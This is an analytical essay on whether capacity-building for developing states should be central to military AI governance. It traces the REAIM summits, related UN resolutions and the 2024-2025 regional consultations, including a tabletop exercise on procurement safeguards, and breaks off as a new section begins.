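# Should capacity-building for developing states be central to military AI governance?

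## What capacity-building means and how the summits on military AI began, 2023 to mid-2024

Since 2023 governments have held a series of summits on how armed forces should develop and use artificial intelligence (AI). The Netherlands and South Korea started the series, called Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), outside the United Nations. Much of the discussion there concerns capacity-building, which means helping a state do something for which it lacks the people, knowledge, institutions or equipment. Many developing states, the lower- and middle-income countries often called the Global South, ask for training, access to technology and a real say in the rules. Others fear that such help will spread military AI to more armies and insurgents, or that it will distract from limits on the military powers that already field these systems.

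Military AI covers far more than weapons, and developing states already use it. *The Global Kaleidoscope of Military AI Governance*, Afina's report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), describes African navies that use AI-enabled surveillance against pirates, and Latin American and Caribbean states that rely on AI in cyber defence because they are short of specialists. Türkiye, Iran and China sell increasingly autonomous drones, which are used in several current wars. States disagree about where the military domain ends. UNIDIR (2025) points out that some countries give their armed forces policing, border control and disaster relief, while others limit them to the battlefield. An army that pursues smugglers needs different rules and training from one that prepares for war with a neighbour.

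In this debate, governance can mean anything from a shared principle to a treaty. Governments may agree in general terms that humans stay accountable for decisions. A defence ministry may write a policy on who must approve a system and how engineers test it. The United States, for example, has had a directive on autonomous weapons since 2012, according to Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit*. International humanitarian law, the rules on the conduct of war, is already binding and applies to AI as to any other means of fighting. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires the Protocol's parties to carry out a legal review before they adopt a weapon, to check that international law allows its use. Some states want a new treaty in addition to this existing law.

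### Three senses of capacity-building

Diplomats use "capacity-building" to mean three different things. The first is building capacity to take part, meaning the staff, knowledge and money a state needs to follow and shape international talks. UNIDIR's training for diplomats aims to build this capacity. The second is building capacity to govern, which is the ability to write a national policy, conduct legal reviews of weapons, buy carefully, test systems and train their users. A navy that can run its own acceptance tests on a patrol drone from a foreign supplier has some of this capacity. The third is access to technology, which means obtaining hardware, data, software or complete AI systems, including by transfer from other states. Examples are the drone itself or the computing power to train a model at home.

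The labels that officials use do not always match these senses. *Key Takeaways of The Military AI, Peace & Security Dialogues 2025*, from the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), sorts the needs that participants named into people, processes and technology. The technology category includes tools for evaluating systems and secure access to data for testing them. Despite the label, these needs concern the capacity to govern, since no weapon or software changes hands.

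Much of the dispute depends on what a speaker means by capacity-building. The fear that it will spread military AI applies strongly to giving states access to technology, but hardly at all to training diplomats. The fear that it will distract from setting limits applies mostly to training, since workshops can fill years of meetings while the states with the most advanced systems accept no limits. However, a delegation that understands the subject is also better placed to demand limits.

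Capacity to govern falls somewhere between the two. *Opinión de Chile sobre la inteligencia artificial en el ámbito militar*, a submission to the United Nations by Chile's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, asks for programmes that would let developing countries take a full part in the debates. It adds that capacity-building can also make it easier to develop, deploy and use military AI responsibly and lawfully. An officer who has learned to test a targeting aid therefore has one less good reason not to buy it. But Irma Argüello of the NPSGlobal Foundation argued in 2026 that most states will buy or license military AI rather than build it, and that they urgently need to be able to judge, audit, supervise and eventually retire what they buy. Training makes these purchases less dangerous if states would make them anyway, but this reply is much weaker if the training leads states to buy sooner. The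 2024 consultations did not test whether it does.

### The Hague, February 2023

The Dutch government announced the first summit at the United Nations General Assembly in 2022 and prepared for it by holding regional consultations with states, talking to industry and running an expert workshop. About 2,000 people came to The Hague on 15 and 16 February 2023. Most of the programme was open to the public, with some 25 panels on subjects from drone swarms to nuclear risk. On the second day, representatives of 80 states, many of them ministers, met in private. The organisers had not invited Russia. According to Just Security, the summit had widened a debate that had previously focused on autonomous weapons, but Western states and their partners were largely driving it.

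The summit produced a Global Commission of experts and a non-binding joint Call to Action. The Government of the Netherlands (2023) expected the commission to clarify what military AI is and to set out conditions for governing it. The *REAIM Call to Action* (Government of the Netherlands, 2023) has 25 paragraphs, most of which open with a verb such as "recognise", "stress" or "invite".

The document mentions developing countries once, in paragraph 15, where the endorsers agree that responsible use requires international exchange so that all states, "especially developing countries", can benefit from the opportunities and deal with the risks. Paragraph 18 invites states to improve general understanding of military AI through research, training courses and "capacity-building activities", and encourages them to share good practices. Paragraph 19 invites states to develop national frameworks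 and strategies.

This is a mild form of capacity to govern. The endorsers commit to an inclusive dialogue, but the text contains nothing on how a small foreign ministry would staff it. The closest provision to access to technology is a line in paragraph 14 about companies sharing good practices on matters including "technological expertise". The text contains no funding commitments, and its invitations go to all states alike, without distinguishing donors from recipients.

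In paragraph 8, the endorsers recognise that a state which adopts AI too late may suffer a military disadvantage, and that one which adopts it without enough research and testing may cause inadvertent harm. A rich state can avoid both risks by testing faster, but a state without laboratories or test ranges doesn't have that option. The endorsers' remedy in the same paragraph is to exchange lessons learnt.

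Fifty-seven is the best count of the states that endorsed the Call. The official list from the Government of the Netherlands (2023) has 57 names, including Palestine, and Ng (2024) used the same figure in *Remarks by Minister for Defence Dr Ng Eng Hen* when speaking for Singapore at the next summit. The South China Morning Post's *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence*, a Reuters report on the day's events, gave "more than 60", and UNIDIR later wrote "over 50".

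Which countries endorsed the text matters more than how many did, because it concerns what developing countries need and few of them supported it at first. Of the 57 endorsers, 24 belong to the European Union, four are African (Morocco, Rwanda, Tunisia and Zimbabwe) and three are Latin American (Chile, Ecuador and El Salvador). China and the United States both endorsed it. India, Brazil and South Africa attended but did not endorse it.

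### The American declaration and the talks on autonomous weapons

The United States used the summit to launch the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which is also non-binding but more specific. The November 2023 version has ten measures. Endorsing states should take steps such as legal reviews, train the people who use or approve AI systems, test those systems throughout their life cycle, and be able to switch them off when they behave in unintended ways. *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023) reprints this version with a commentary. Steene, a Pentagon adviser, helped develop the Declaration, so the commentary gives an insider's view.

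All of this takes lawyers, engineers and instructors. The endorsers' commitments include further discussion and promoting "effective implementation", but not helping states that lack such staff. The U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), the announcement that opened the implementation phase, does mention capacity-building activities, and it lists Liberia, Libya, Malawi and Morocco among the endorsers.

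Support grew from 32 states on 1 November 2023 to 54 by the following March (Akin Gump, *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI*, 2024). Breaking Defense (2024) reported that the agenda of the March meeting, which 60 countries attended, drew heavily on the Pentagon's own approach, including its ethics principles and an online toolkit for officials. This is one model of capacity-building, in which the state with the most experience teaches its methods to the rest. It is efficient, but it leaves the other states with rules that another country wrote for a much larger army.

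Talks on autonomous weapons began before either text. A group of governmental experts has met for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that bans or restricts particular arms. In 2019 the group produced 11 non-binding principles. It decides by consensus, so a single state can block the ban that many governments and campaigners want.

The new agenda of responsible use looked weak to them. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots criticised the commitments, and the Arms Control Association published *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023). A week after The Hague, Latin American and Caribbean states met in Costa Rica and called for a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons. Many developing states were already asking for limits on all countries before anyone consulted them about receiving help.

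### The consultations of 2024

Before the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, the Dutch and South Korean governments and their partners held five regional consultations: in Singapore in February, in Istanbul and online (for Europe and North America) in May, and in Nairobi and Santiago in June. The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation in Geneva, opened each of the four in-person meetings with a day of forecasting exercises. One scenario concerned buying a surveillance system from abroad, and another concerned making decisions under time pressure in a tense situation. Officials then discussed six questions, including what the region's main challenges were, how it viewed humanitarian law, and what should come next.

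The meetings included states that had not endorsed the Call to Action from The Hague. India was one of 15 countries at the Singapore meeting. *Nairobi hosts first workshop on responsible use of AI in military* (Mwende, 2024) lists 12 visiting African states, including South Africa, of which only Morocco and Rwanda had endorsed it. Brazil was one of 13 Latin American and Caribbean states in Santiago, of which three had endorsed it. Kenya and Costa Rica, both co-hosts, were not on the Dutch list of endorsing states either. RSIS (2026), the Singapore research institute, later described the consultations as "a model of inclusive multilateral dialogue". RSIS has a stake in that judgement because it helped organise the first consultation, but the attendance supports it.

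The public account of what the delegates said comes mostly from Yasmin Afina, who attended all five meetings and drafted UNIDIR's report. The report attributes few views to named states. It tends to use phrases such as "states generally agree" or "a number of states" without giving counts, so a reader cannot tell whether three delegations held a view or thirteen. The Netherlands and South Korea, which convened the meetings, also help fund the UNIDIR programme behind the report. The account of the second round of consultations, in 2025, has the same weakness. *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (Afina, 2026) again has Afina as its only author and was funded by South Korea and Spain, two of the convenors.

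The 2024 report is therefore good evidence of which subjects came up and where, but it can't reliably show how many states cared about each one or what they would have traded for it. Signed statements offer some check. In its statement, Chile wanted both a fuller part in the talks and help with responsible use, which matches the report. But Chile had co-hosted a consultation and endorsed the Call, so it was already inclined to agree.

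Afina found six points on which the regions converged:

- the opportunities that responsible military AI offers
- compliance with international law and ethics
- the human element as the basis of accountability
- the involvement of companies, academics and civil society
- regional dialogue
- capacity-building

The five differences were in local circumstances, legal traditions, the ranking of risks, the resources states have and spend, and the "desired endgame", meaning whether the process should lead to a treaty, a code of conduct or nothing new.

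Capacity-building belongs on both lists. Every region stressed it, but Afina records, under resources, that states differ widely in what they set aside for it. Some run centres of excellence, while most armed forces may have no dedicated AI staff, only people who handle AI along with cyber defence and other new technology. Agreement that training matters has little practical effect while nobody has settled who pays for it.

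The participants discussed three models. International and regional organisations could provide training, as the Organization of American States has done on cyber security, to the satisfaction of many Latin American and Caribbean governments. States could build capacity internally, across ministries that often pursue competing policies. They could also form partnerships with companies, ranging from formal information exchanges to joint tabletop exercises. All three models concern knowledge, and none would transfer systems or chips between countries. Requests for access came up elsewhere in the discussions. African delegates, for example, wanted technical working groups on data and computing power, which Afina links to "equitable and safe technology transfers".

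African states put regional unity first and generally preferred a regional instrument to a global one. Many were waiting for the African Union's continental AI strategy and meant to build it into their own laws. Ministers adopted the strategy on 17 June 2024, eleven days after the Nairobi consultation. There was also support for home-grown AI that would reduce dependence on Western technology. Mwende reported that Defence Secretary Aden Duale of Kenya, the host country, spoke of using AI to strengthen defence, and that the armed forces chief, Charles Kahariri, called a comprehensive regulatory framework essential.

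Asian states focused mainly on the sea. They want AI to monitor maritime borders, partly because vessels far from shore often lose their communication links and must operate alone. Since much of their equipment comes from abroad, they insisted on thorough acceptance tests in local conditions, which are a practical form of governance capacity. Some states would prohibit certain uses because of the humanitarian harm, while others preferred to judge case by case and feared that blanket bans would deprive them of useful tools.

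Latin American and Caribbean states worry more about organised crime than about war between states, so they give more weight to human rights law, which also applies in peacetime. Small states see AI as a substitute for analysts and officers they lack. Some governments feared that prohibitions would limit their ability to fight armed groups that have AI themselves. Smaller Caribbean states said that they consent to larger powers' operations against crime on their territory, which often use AI, but frequently cannot find out how the systems work or hold anyone accountable for them. Training would help these states ask better questions, but the intervening state has the answers, and Afina proposes transparency standards for such operations.

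## The Seoul summit of September 2024 and what its text promised developing states

The second summit met in Seoul on 9 and 10 September 2024, three months after the last of the regional consultations. South Korea and the Netherlands hosted it with Singapore, the United Kingdom and Kenya, so an African government now helped run the process. Daum News' *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024), a Korea Herald report, put attendance at 1,952 people from 96 countries, including 38 officials of ministerial rank. Korean companies demonstrated military AI in a hotel lobby and, according to South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024), promoted their products to the foreign visitors.

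The summit's outcome text, the Blueprint for Action, is non-binding, like the Call to Action before it. The ministry counted 61 supporting states when the summit closed. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Palayer and Bruun, 2025), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, gives a later count of 63. Pakistan endorsed the Blueprint, as did Kenya, which had not endorsed the Call. China, India and Israel attended but did not endorse it. In all, roughly 30 governments sent a representative but withheld their support, Lee reported for Reuters in *Sixty countries endorse ‘blueprint’ for AI use in military; China opts out*. The organisers again left out Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine.

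China's refusal drew the most attention because China had endorsed the Call a year earlier. According to Fox News, its foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, gave no reason at a press conference the next day and pointed to China's own Global Initiative for AI Governance. Training was probably not the obstacle, since the head of the Chinese delegation, Ma Shengkun, encouraged all countries to assess risks and train personnel, according to Global Times' *Chinese delegation elaborates on China’s principles of AI governance at summit* (2024).

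The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit* (2024) offers two explanations: China wants no constraints on its military competition with the United States, and it prefers frameworks made at the United Nations to those it sees as Western. Both are outsiders' inferences. The first is weakened by the fact that a non-binding text would have constrained China very little. The second fits China's actions at the United Nations two months earlier, when it put forward its own resolution on capacity-building.

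### What the Blueprint promises

The Blueprint (REAIM, 2024) has 20 paragraphs on peace and security, implementation, and future governance, and mentions developing countries only in paragraph 15. There the endorsers stress the importance of capacity-building, both to let those countries take a full part in discussions on governance (capacity to take part) and to help states develop, deploy and use military AI responsibly (capacity to govern). The earlier Call to Action had included developing countries among those who should benefit from the technology and deal with its risks, and the Blueprint also treats them as participants in making the rules.

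In paragraph 16, the endorsers "commit" to stronger international cooperation on capacity-building. They use that verb in only two other places, both times to promise more dialogue, so capacity-building ranks fairly high in the text. But the cooperation is meant to reduce "the knowledge gap" on responsible development and use, which courses, manuals and exchange visits can narrow. Paragraph 16 does not cover equipment that a navy may also lack, such as a test range or computers for checking a supplier's software.

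Paragraph 6 of the Blueprint comes closest to addressing access to technology, but it is mainly about restricting it. The endorsers want robust controls to stop "irresponsible actors" from acquiring and misusing potentially harmful military AI. They add that these controls should not hinder "equitable access" to the benefits of AI "in other non-military domains". This would protect a health ministry that wants diagnostic software, but not an army that wants a surveillance drone. States can still lawfully sell military technology, but the Blueprint gives a developing state no basis for challenging a supplier's refusal. The text also leaves "irresponsible actors" undefined, so whoever controls the export decides who they are.

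The Blueprint says military personnel should be able to understand, explain and trace what an AI system produces. Paragraph 10 lists testing protocols, accreditation, national oversight, continuous monitoring and training programmes as subjects for further work, and paragraph 11 encourages legal reviews. All of this takes permanent staff, but the endorsers set no budget or deadline for helping states that lack them, and gave no organisation the job of arranging the help. States with large research programmes got something more definite in paragraph 12, an assurance that efforts on responsible AI do not hamper research, development and innovation.

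In *Closing Remarks by H.E. Cho Tae-yul*, South Korea's foreign minister called the Blueprint a foundation and said that governments still had to develop measures for implementing it (Cho, 2024). Giacomo Persi Paoli, who heads UNIDIR's security and technology programme, told Reuters that it was an incremental step and that moving too fast could put many countries off. That concern is a reasonable defence of cautious language on weapons, but a less convincing explanation for the lack of money, since a funded training programme would hardly have driven away the states asking for one.

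### The case for making capacity-building central

One argument for capacity-building is that rules have little authority over states that took no part in making them. About a third of the world's governments endorsed the Blueprint. In *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2025), UN Secretary-General António Guterres encouraged states to consider capacity-building so that all of them could participate meaningfully in UN talks on military AI. According to the same report, some governments complained that initiatives outside the UN had not taken every state's views into account.

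The argument assumes that absent states would take part if they could. Responses to the Secretary-General's request for views give this assumption some support. His office wrote to all states in February 2025, and 31 replied by the deadline of 11 April. Fifteen of these were European, and Egypt was the only African state. *The Nuts and Bolts of the Governance of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Afina and Persi Paoli, 2025) describes a similar problem among organisations outside government in the Global South, which often lack the capacity to prepare submissions and do not always hear of such requests.

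But governments may not reply for other reasons. Kenya also missed the deadline, although its defence minister, Soipan Tuya, had told the Seoul summit that Kenya would help lead the resolution behind the request. An officer from its defence ministry also spoke at a United Nations webinar on military AI that spring, so ignorance of the subject is an unlikely explanation. Kenya may have been short of staff or had more pressing business. The argument is weaker still for the 30 or so governments that came to the summit but declined to endorse its text. China, India and Israel have plenty of diplomats and engineers, and training would not have changed their minds.

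A more practical argument is that states cannot carry out principles without people and institutions. Afina found wide support in the 2024 consultations for training everyone who handles a system, including the officials who evaluate and buy it. States also wanted companies to be taught international law, because some kinds of support for a war effort might make a firm a lawful target.

In a webinar summarised in the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Second MAPS Dialogue on Capacity Building and International Cooperation* (2025), Major Jamal Hassan of Kenya's Ministry of Defence called for specialised courses for military personnel that combine technical skill with ethics. He also stressed the need to keep trained people. If an officer learns to evaluate targeting software and then leaves for a private company, the ministry has to train someone else.

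This argument assumes that states that fall short are unable to comply rather than unwilling. That is plausible for a small defence ministry with no AI staff, but not for a well-equipped army that decides to risk civilians' lives. Some obstacles are also domestic. Valeria Chiappini Koscina, speaking about Chile in the same webinar, described ministries that struggle to work together and legislation that omits military AI. Foreign trainers can explain why this is a problem but cannot reorganise Chile's government.

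States also have to decide what to teach. Afina and Persi Paoli observe that details of how states will implement regulation are "consistently missing", even though everyone agrees that the subject is technical. For example, Additional Protocol I does not prescribe a method for legal review, and software that serves many purposes is harder to examine than a missile. Rich states, too, are still working out how to do these reviews, so training can pass on their current methods but not a settled answer.

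Rachel Adams, head of the Global Center on AI Governance, based her argument on equality in a plenary panel in Seoul. In *Bridging the AI Divide*, the center's summary of the talk, Adams warns that the gap between countries could produce an arms race that disadvantages many African countries, small islands and poor landlocked states. She proposes partnerships to bring them technology, training and capacity-building. Argentina likewise told the Secretary-General that military AI could entrench technological asymmetries between states.

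Adams acknowledged that donated machines might not close the gap in computing power, since even many European countries are far behind the United States and China. Poorer states could adapt existing models instead of building their own, but those models can be biased when used outside the West, and correcting the bias takes skills that are in short supply. Sharing technology and data in conflict-prone regions also needs legal safeguards against misuse.

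The argument from equality also concerns who writes the rules. The Blueprint is not legally binding, but governments hope that texts like it will become norms. A state that cannot test AI systems will have little influence on what counts as adequate testing, and may later have to meet a standard that others wrote. Capacity-building would give it some say. Limits on the strongest armies would also narrow the gap, and many developing states want them. In April 2024, members of the West African bloc ECOWAS called for urgent negotiations on a binding instrument on autonomous weapons, as Palayer and Bruun report. The argument from equality therefore shows that the gap matters, but not, by itself, that capacity-building should take priority over such limits.

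### The missing resources

Four months after the summit, Manoj Harjani of RSIS published the most direct criticism of the Blueprint's promises, *The REAIM “Blueprint for Action” Needs Skin in the Game* (2025). He welcomes the Blueprint as a step forward and praises the consultations for giving smaller and poorer countries a voice, but he finds no guidance on implementation in the text and no institution through which states could commit resources. Without such commitments, he argues, the Blueprint cannot advance the governance of military AI. Legal reviews are an example of the difficulty, since only a few countries can conduct them.

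Harjani proposes several remedies. Each of the five co-hosts could lead a working group on one subject, and states that endorsed the Blueprint could pay for the Global Commission of experts to support implementation. The regional consultations could become permanent, and he suggests that countries might contribute more willingly to a regional fund than to a global body where they have less influence. None of these proposals needs a treaty, and the American Political Declaration already had three working groups by then, on testing and safeguards, on training and documentation, and on legal and senior oversight. Harjani does not estimate what his proposals would cost, so it is hard to judge how much he is asking of the co-hosts.

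Harjani's evidence strengthens the practical argument for capacity-building, but it also shows that governments can welcome consultation without endorsing the text that follows. Asian states had their own consultation, yet by January 2025 only three of the ten members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) had endorsed the Blueprint: Singapore, Brunei and the Philippines. Money would not remove every obstacle either. Harjani expects ASEAN members' preference for not interfering in one another's internal affairs to complicate regional work on legal reviews.

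### China's resolution and the competition for support

On 1 July 2024, ten weeks before the Seoul summit, the UN General Assembly adopted China's resolution on capacity-building. It passed unanimously with more than 140 co-sponsors, according to Xinhua's *UNGA adopts China-proposed resolution on global AI cooperation* (2024). Its provisions are much fuller than the Blueprint's. In *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), the General Assembly encourages states to increase financing and technical assistance for developing countries, and lists joint laboratories, training centres, help with national strategies, and technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms".

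The preamble limits the resolution to the non-military domain and says that it "does not touch the development or use of artificial intelligence for military purposes". A government therefore cannot cite it to support a request for military technology, or as evidence that China has promised any. The restriction is harder to maintain in practice, because an engineer who trains at a civilian centre can later work for the army. The resolution is also voluntary and specifies no funding amounts.

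China nonetheless had much to gain from the resolution, which calls for a "non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. The United States restricts China's access to advanced chips, so such an environment would benefit China as well as poorer countries. China Daily's *Resolution aims to bolster global efforts, advocates equitable access to benefits* (2024) put that aim in its opening sentence. By 2025 similar language had entered the military debate. The Secretary-General's report records a call to avoid "discriminatory export control" but does not name the states behind it.

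The United States had already appealed to developing states. A resolution it led in March 2024 urged countries to cooperate with them and support them, as Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024) reported. China then presented the many co-sponsors of its own resolution as proof of leadership, a claim repeated in the headline of Xinhua's *China leads global AI cooperation as 140 nations co-sponsor UN resolution* (2024). Capacity-building suits both powers because it lets them offer developing states something without accepting any limit on their own forces. Developing states can benefit from this rivalry, since each power has a reason to offer more than the other, but so far both have offered mostly words.

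South Korea and the Netherlands took the summits' ideas to the General Assembly that autumn. Their resolution, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024), was the Assembly's first on military AI and passed on 24 December 2024 by 159 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions. Russia and North Korea voted against it, and Russia objected, among other things, that it reflected the views of a non-inclusive group of states. In the resolution, states resolve to "bridge the divides between countries" on responsible military AI. They ask one another to help developing countries voluntarily, by exchanging good practices and lessons learned. The provisions on financing, laboratories and technology transfer are all in the civilian resolution.

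## Access to technology and the fear of spreading military AI in the 2025 consultations

Developing states want technology for their armed forces too, and in 2025 that request became more prominent in the REAIM discussions. Spain, South Korea and the Netherlands convened a second round of regional consultations before the third summit, which was held in A Coruña in February 2026. Asia-Pacific states met in Seoul in May. In June, European and North American states met in Geneva, and states from West Asia and the Middle East met in Islamabad. African states met in Nairobi in August, and Latin American and Caribbean states met in New York in December, only eight weeks before the summit. The main source for what delegates said at these meetings is Afina's second report, which again rarely names states.

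The models of capacity-building discussed in 2024 all concerned knowledge. In 2025, participants also raised local computing capacity, data warehouses and technology transfer. They wanted equitable access to hardware, and hoped REAIM could work out what "responsible transfers of technology" would involve. A supplier could read that phrase as a condition on how the buyer uses the equipment, while a buyer could read it as the supplier's duty to disclose faults.

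Other requests involved no equipment. Participants proposed training trainers, who would teach their own colleagues, and creating a neutral body within the United Nations to coordinate regional programmes. They also suggested a UN-led index of national readiness to show what help each state needs, but publishing it would also show neighbours and arms sellers where an army is weak.

Participants still asked what capacity-building involves in practice, how to set priorities and in what order to proceed. With international aid shrinking, some also wondered which institution could deliver the programmes. Without agreement on what capacity-building involves, donors can say they have met the request whether they fund a law course or ship servers.

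### Complaints about voice

Some obstacles to participation had little to do with expertise. According to Afina, a number of participants saw REAIM as Western-led, and some worried about double standards. A few states wanted to know how the hosts decided whom to invite. Others mentioned visa problems and the reliance on English. Endorsing the Blueprint for Action can require clearance from several ministries, yet a few delegations first saw the text at the Seoul summit. Others had commented on a draft online. Hosts had sometimes sent separate invitations to different ministries of the same government, which caused friction within it.

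The hosts could fix much of this cheaply by circulating drafts earlier and translating them, although the extra comments would make a text harder to agree on. Training does little to help diplomats take part if they cannot get visas.

More fundamentally, many states preferred the United Nations as the forum because its rules of procedure are clear and every state has a seat. Some also lacked the resources to follow both processes properly. Pakistan, which had endorsed the Blueprint and co-hosted the Islamabad meeting, told the UN Secretary-General that initiatives outside the organisation lack universal participation and formal legitimacy. Dawn's *Pakistan calls for AI to be regulated under UN charter* (2025) linked Pakistan's position to a wider worry among developing nations that powerful states will shape the rules to their advantage.

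### National policies and endorsement

States that already had a national AI policy said in the consultations that it had helped them endorse the summit texts. States without one gave that as a reason for not endorsing them, and some had no ministry clearly responsible for military AI. These accounts are the most direct evidence that a state's capacity to govern AI affects its support for international rules. Officials cannot easily check a draft against a policy their government has yet to write. But the evidence is self-reported, and some governments may have cited a missing policy because it was more polite than saying they disagreed.

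Several states in Latin America and the Caribbean disagreed. They feared that the Blueprint's language on nuclear weapons could legitimise such weapons, and some wanted more emphasis on preventing risks.

African participants reported steady progress on national strategies, many of which had emerged in 2024 and 2025. They gave the 2024 consultations some of the credit for raising awareness. Afina takes this as a sign of REAIM's influence. The timing fits, but other causes could also explain the progress. The African Union's continental AI strategy also dates from mid-2024, and according to another United Nations report, a growing number of states have adopted strategies for AI in the military and security domains. Some of the documents participants cited are general AI strategies, which governments might have written without any summit on military AI.

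The people who credited the 2024 consultations were also guests at the next round. A fairer test would compare African states that attended in 2024 with similar states that did not, but nobody at the consultations offered such a comparison. The meetings may still have helped, since some participants said regional discussions had prompted their own ministries to work together.

### What three developing states told the United Nations

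The Secretary-General's 2025 request for views, made under General Assembly resolution 79/239, focused on areas other than autonomous weapons. UNIDIR published a briefing note to help states reply, a small example of building capacity to take part. The resulting report, the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025), lists capacity-building among states' priorities for future dialogue and includes technology transfer under that heading. In the annexed submissions, developing states disagree about what the technology should be for.

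Egypt makes the broadest claim. It wants investment in people, technology transfer and shared knowledge so that developing countries can benefit from military applications of AI. It defends the right of states to acquire AI and other dual-use (civilian and military) technologies, and opposes discriminatory export controls. But it also seeks a binding ban on autonomous weapons that operate without human control, and wants the talks to concentrate on command and control, target selection and offensive systems. This would bring the closest scrutiny to some of the systems that Egypt says states have a right to acquire.

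Mexico is much warier. It wants new technology to serve peaceful uses "rather than the pursuit of a more efficient military machine". It would build capacities that support compliance with rules and respect for international law. Mexico also insists that nobody should read the word "responsible" as acceptance of autonomous, AI-enabled military capabilities.

Indonesia takes a precautionary approach but also opposes conditions or barriers that would restrict developing countries' access to AI, and it asks for technology transfer, joint research and technical training. Its position goes further than the Blueprint, which protects equitable access only outside the military domain. Chile, which endorsed the Blueprint, repeated that limit almost word for word in its submission.

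A programme that gave an army surveillance software would suit Egypt's position but fit poorly with Mexico's, while a course on legal review would suit all of the governments' positions. Governments can therefore agree on training more easily than on access to technology, even though some of them want access most.

### The objection that help spreads military AI

Capacity-building could spread military AI in two ways. The army that receives help becomes better able to use such systems, and the software, equipment or trained people may later end up elsewhere. Software is especially hard to contain because a thief can copy it without removing the original.

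African participants worried most about this second route, and stressed the harm that the spread of AI to non-state armed groups could do to local communities. Across the regions, participants said that insurgents, gangs and other such groups already use AI for logistics, financing, disinformation and combat. Some raised the prospect of small projectiles that find and track targets on their own. In the United Nations report, several states call the proliferation of AI capabilities potentially destabilising, and the report notes that no multilateral framework controls the spread of weapons that integrate AI. Pakistan warns of new arms races and of acquisition by armed groups.

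In the 2025 consultations, the fear that military AI will spread comes mainly from governments, and it concerns the technology rather than training. Egypt, Mexico and Indonesia all worry that military AI will reach non-state groups, yet all three ask for capacity-building, and none opposes such help because the technology might spread. Outside government, Project Ploughshares' *Submission to the UNSG on Artificial intelligence in the military domain* names the dual-use nature of AI as a pressing concern.

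Some Latin American and Caribbean states refused to count greater lethality as an "opportunity" of responsible AI, because they saw the two ideas as contradictory. They welcomed AI for logistics, recruitment, humanitarian support and peacekeeping. By contrast, some states argued that modern warfare makes it a responsible duty to adopt military AI, provided its use complies with international law. A donor that tried to satisfy the first group by supporting only uses that involve no force could still help an army fight, because an army that learns to plan relief convoys with AI can plan the supply of an offensive in much the same way.

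Participants valued open-source AI, which anyone can download and adapt, as an affordable route to the technology for the Global South, but recognised that it also increases the risk of proliferation. A defence ministry can examine an open model without a supplier's permission, but an armed group can download the same model, and refusing to train the ministry would not prevent that. However, adapting a general model to recognise vehicles in drone footage takes skill, which training can spread.

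Participants discussed remedies such as licences graded by risk, technical means of tracing systems, and end-user agreements, in which a buyer accepts limits on who may use a product. These remedies suit finished products better than freely available software. They also depend on officials who keep inventories and check them, so a state needs some capacity to govern before it can prevent leaks.

One reply is Argüello's point that most states will buy military AI and need to be able to judge it. Afina reports that most states at the consultations expected to buy from abroad rather than develop their own, which supports this point. If the REAIM hosts refused to help, these buyers could turn to other suppliers, such as the Turkish, Iranian and Chinese makers of increasingly autonomous drones. (Iran, though, told the Secretary-General that it supports the "exclusively peaceful application of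 AI".) Participants in the consultations also warned that buyers in the Global South may have no effective legal remedy against a foreign supplier unless contracts settle who is liable after a sale.

This reply justifies teaching a state to examine what it buys, but not giving it more systems.

### What buyers wanted from a supplier

At each consultation, UNIDIR ran a tabletop exercise that shows which safeguards buyers would put first. Participants played officials who had two months to buy three AI systems during an escalating fictional conflict. Each participant chose three of ten safeguards for each system. One system was decision-support software, which would advise commanders on matters including the use of force. The table gives the percentage of each region's votes that went to each of five safeguards for this system.

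| Safeguard | Africa | Asia-Pacific | Europe and North America | Latin America and Caribbean | West Asia and Middle East |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated legal reviews | 17.1 | 17.9 | 16.1 | 18.5 | 17.6 |
| Independent third-party review | 2.3 | 1.1 | 16.1 | 11.1 | 4.4 |
| Buyer's full control of maintenance | 14.7 | 4.2 | 3.2 | 0 | 14.7 |
| Access to training data and test records | 17.1 | 14.7 | 3.2 | 14.8 | 13.2 |
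| Supplier's duty to keep the system reliable | 20.9 | 18.9 | 16.1 | 7.4 | 7.4 |

Repeated legal reviews drew strong support in every region. Regions differed most on training data and test records, which received at least 13 per cent of the votes in four regions but only 3.2 per cent in Europe and North America. One likely reason is that many states in the other regions buy systems developed for use elsewhere. Some participants feared that a system with no exposure to local conditions would be biased.

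Participants from Africa and West Asia also cast a large share of their votes for taking over maintenance from the supplier. Yet Afina notes that, across the consultations, most participants who wanted full control said they lacked the people and technical means to maintain such advanced systems. This is a strong argument for training, because a contract can give a ministry control that it can't exercise. Independent reviewers could supply some of the missing expertise, but participants worried about confidentiality.

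The figures are only a rough guide. The Latin American percentages move in steps of 3.7 points, which suggests about 27 votes from nine people. The published figures for Europe and North America add up to about 93 per cent, not 100. Company representatives, academics and members of civil society took part alongside officials. Because the scenario began after the decision to buy, the exercise could not show whether better-informed officials would have bought the system.

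### How five kinds of help differ in risk

The risk of spreading military AI depends on the kind of help a state receives. The judgements here are the author's, not findings of the consultations. Suppose, for example, that a lower-income state fighting an insurgency buys a decision-support system that combines drone video with intelligence reports and suggests possible targets.

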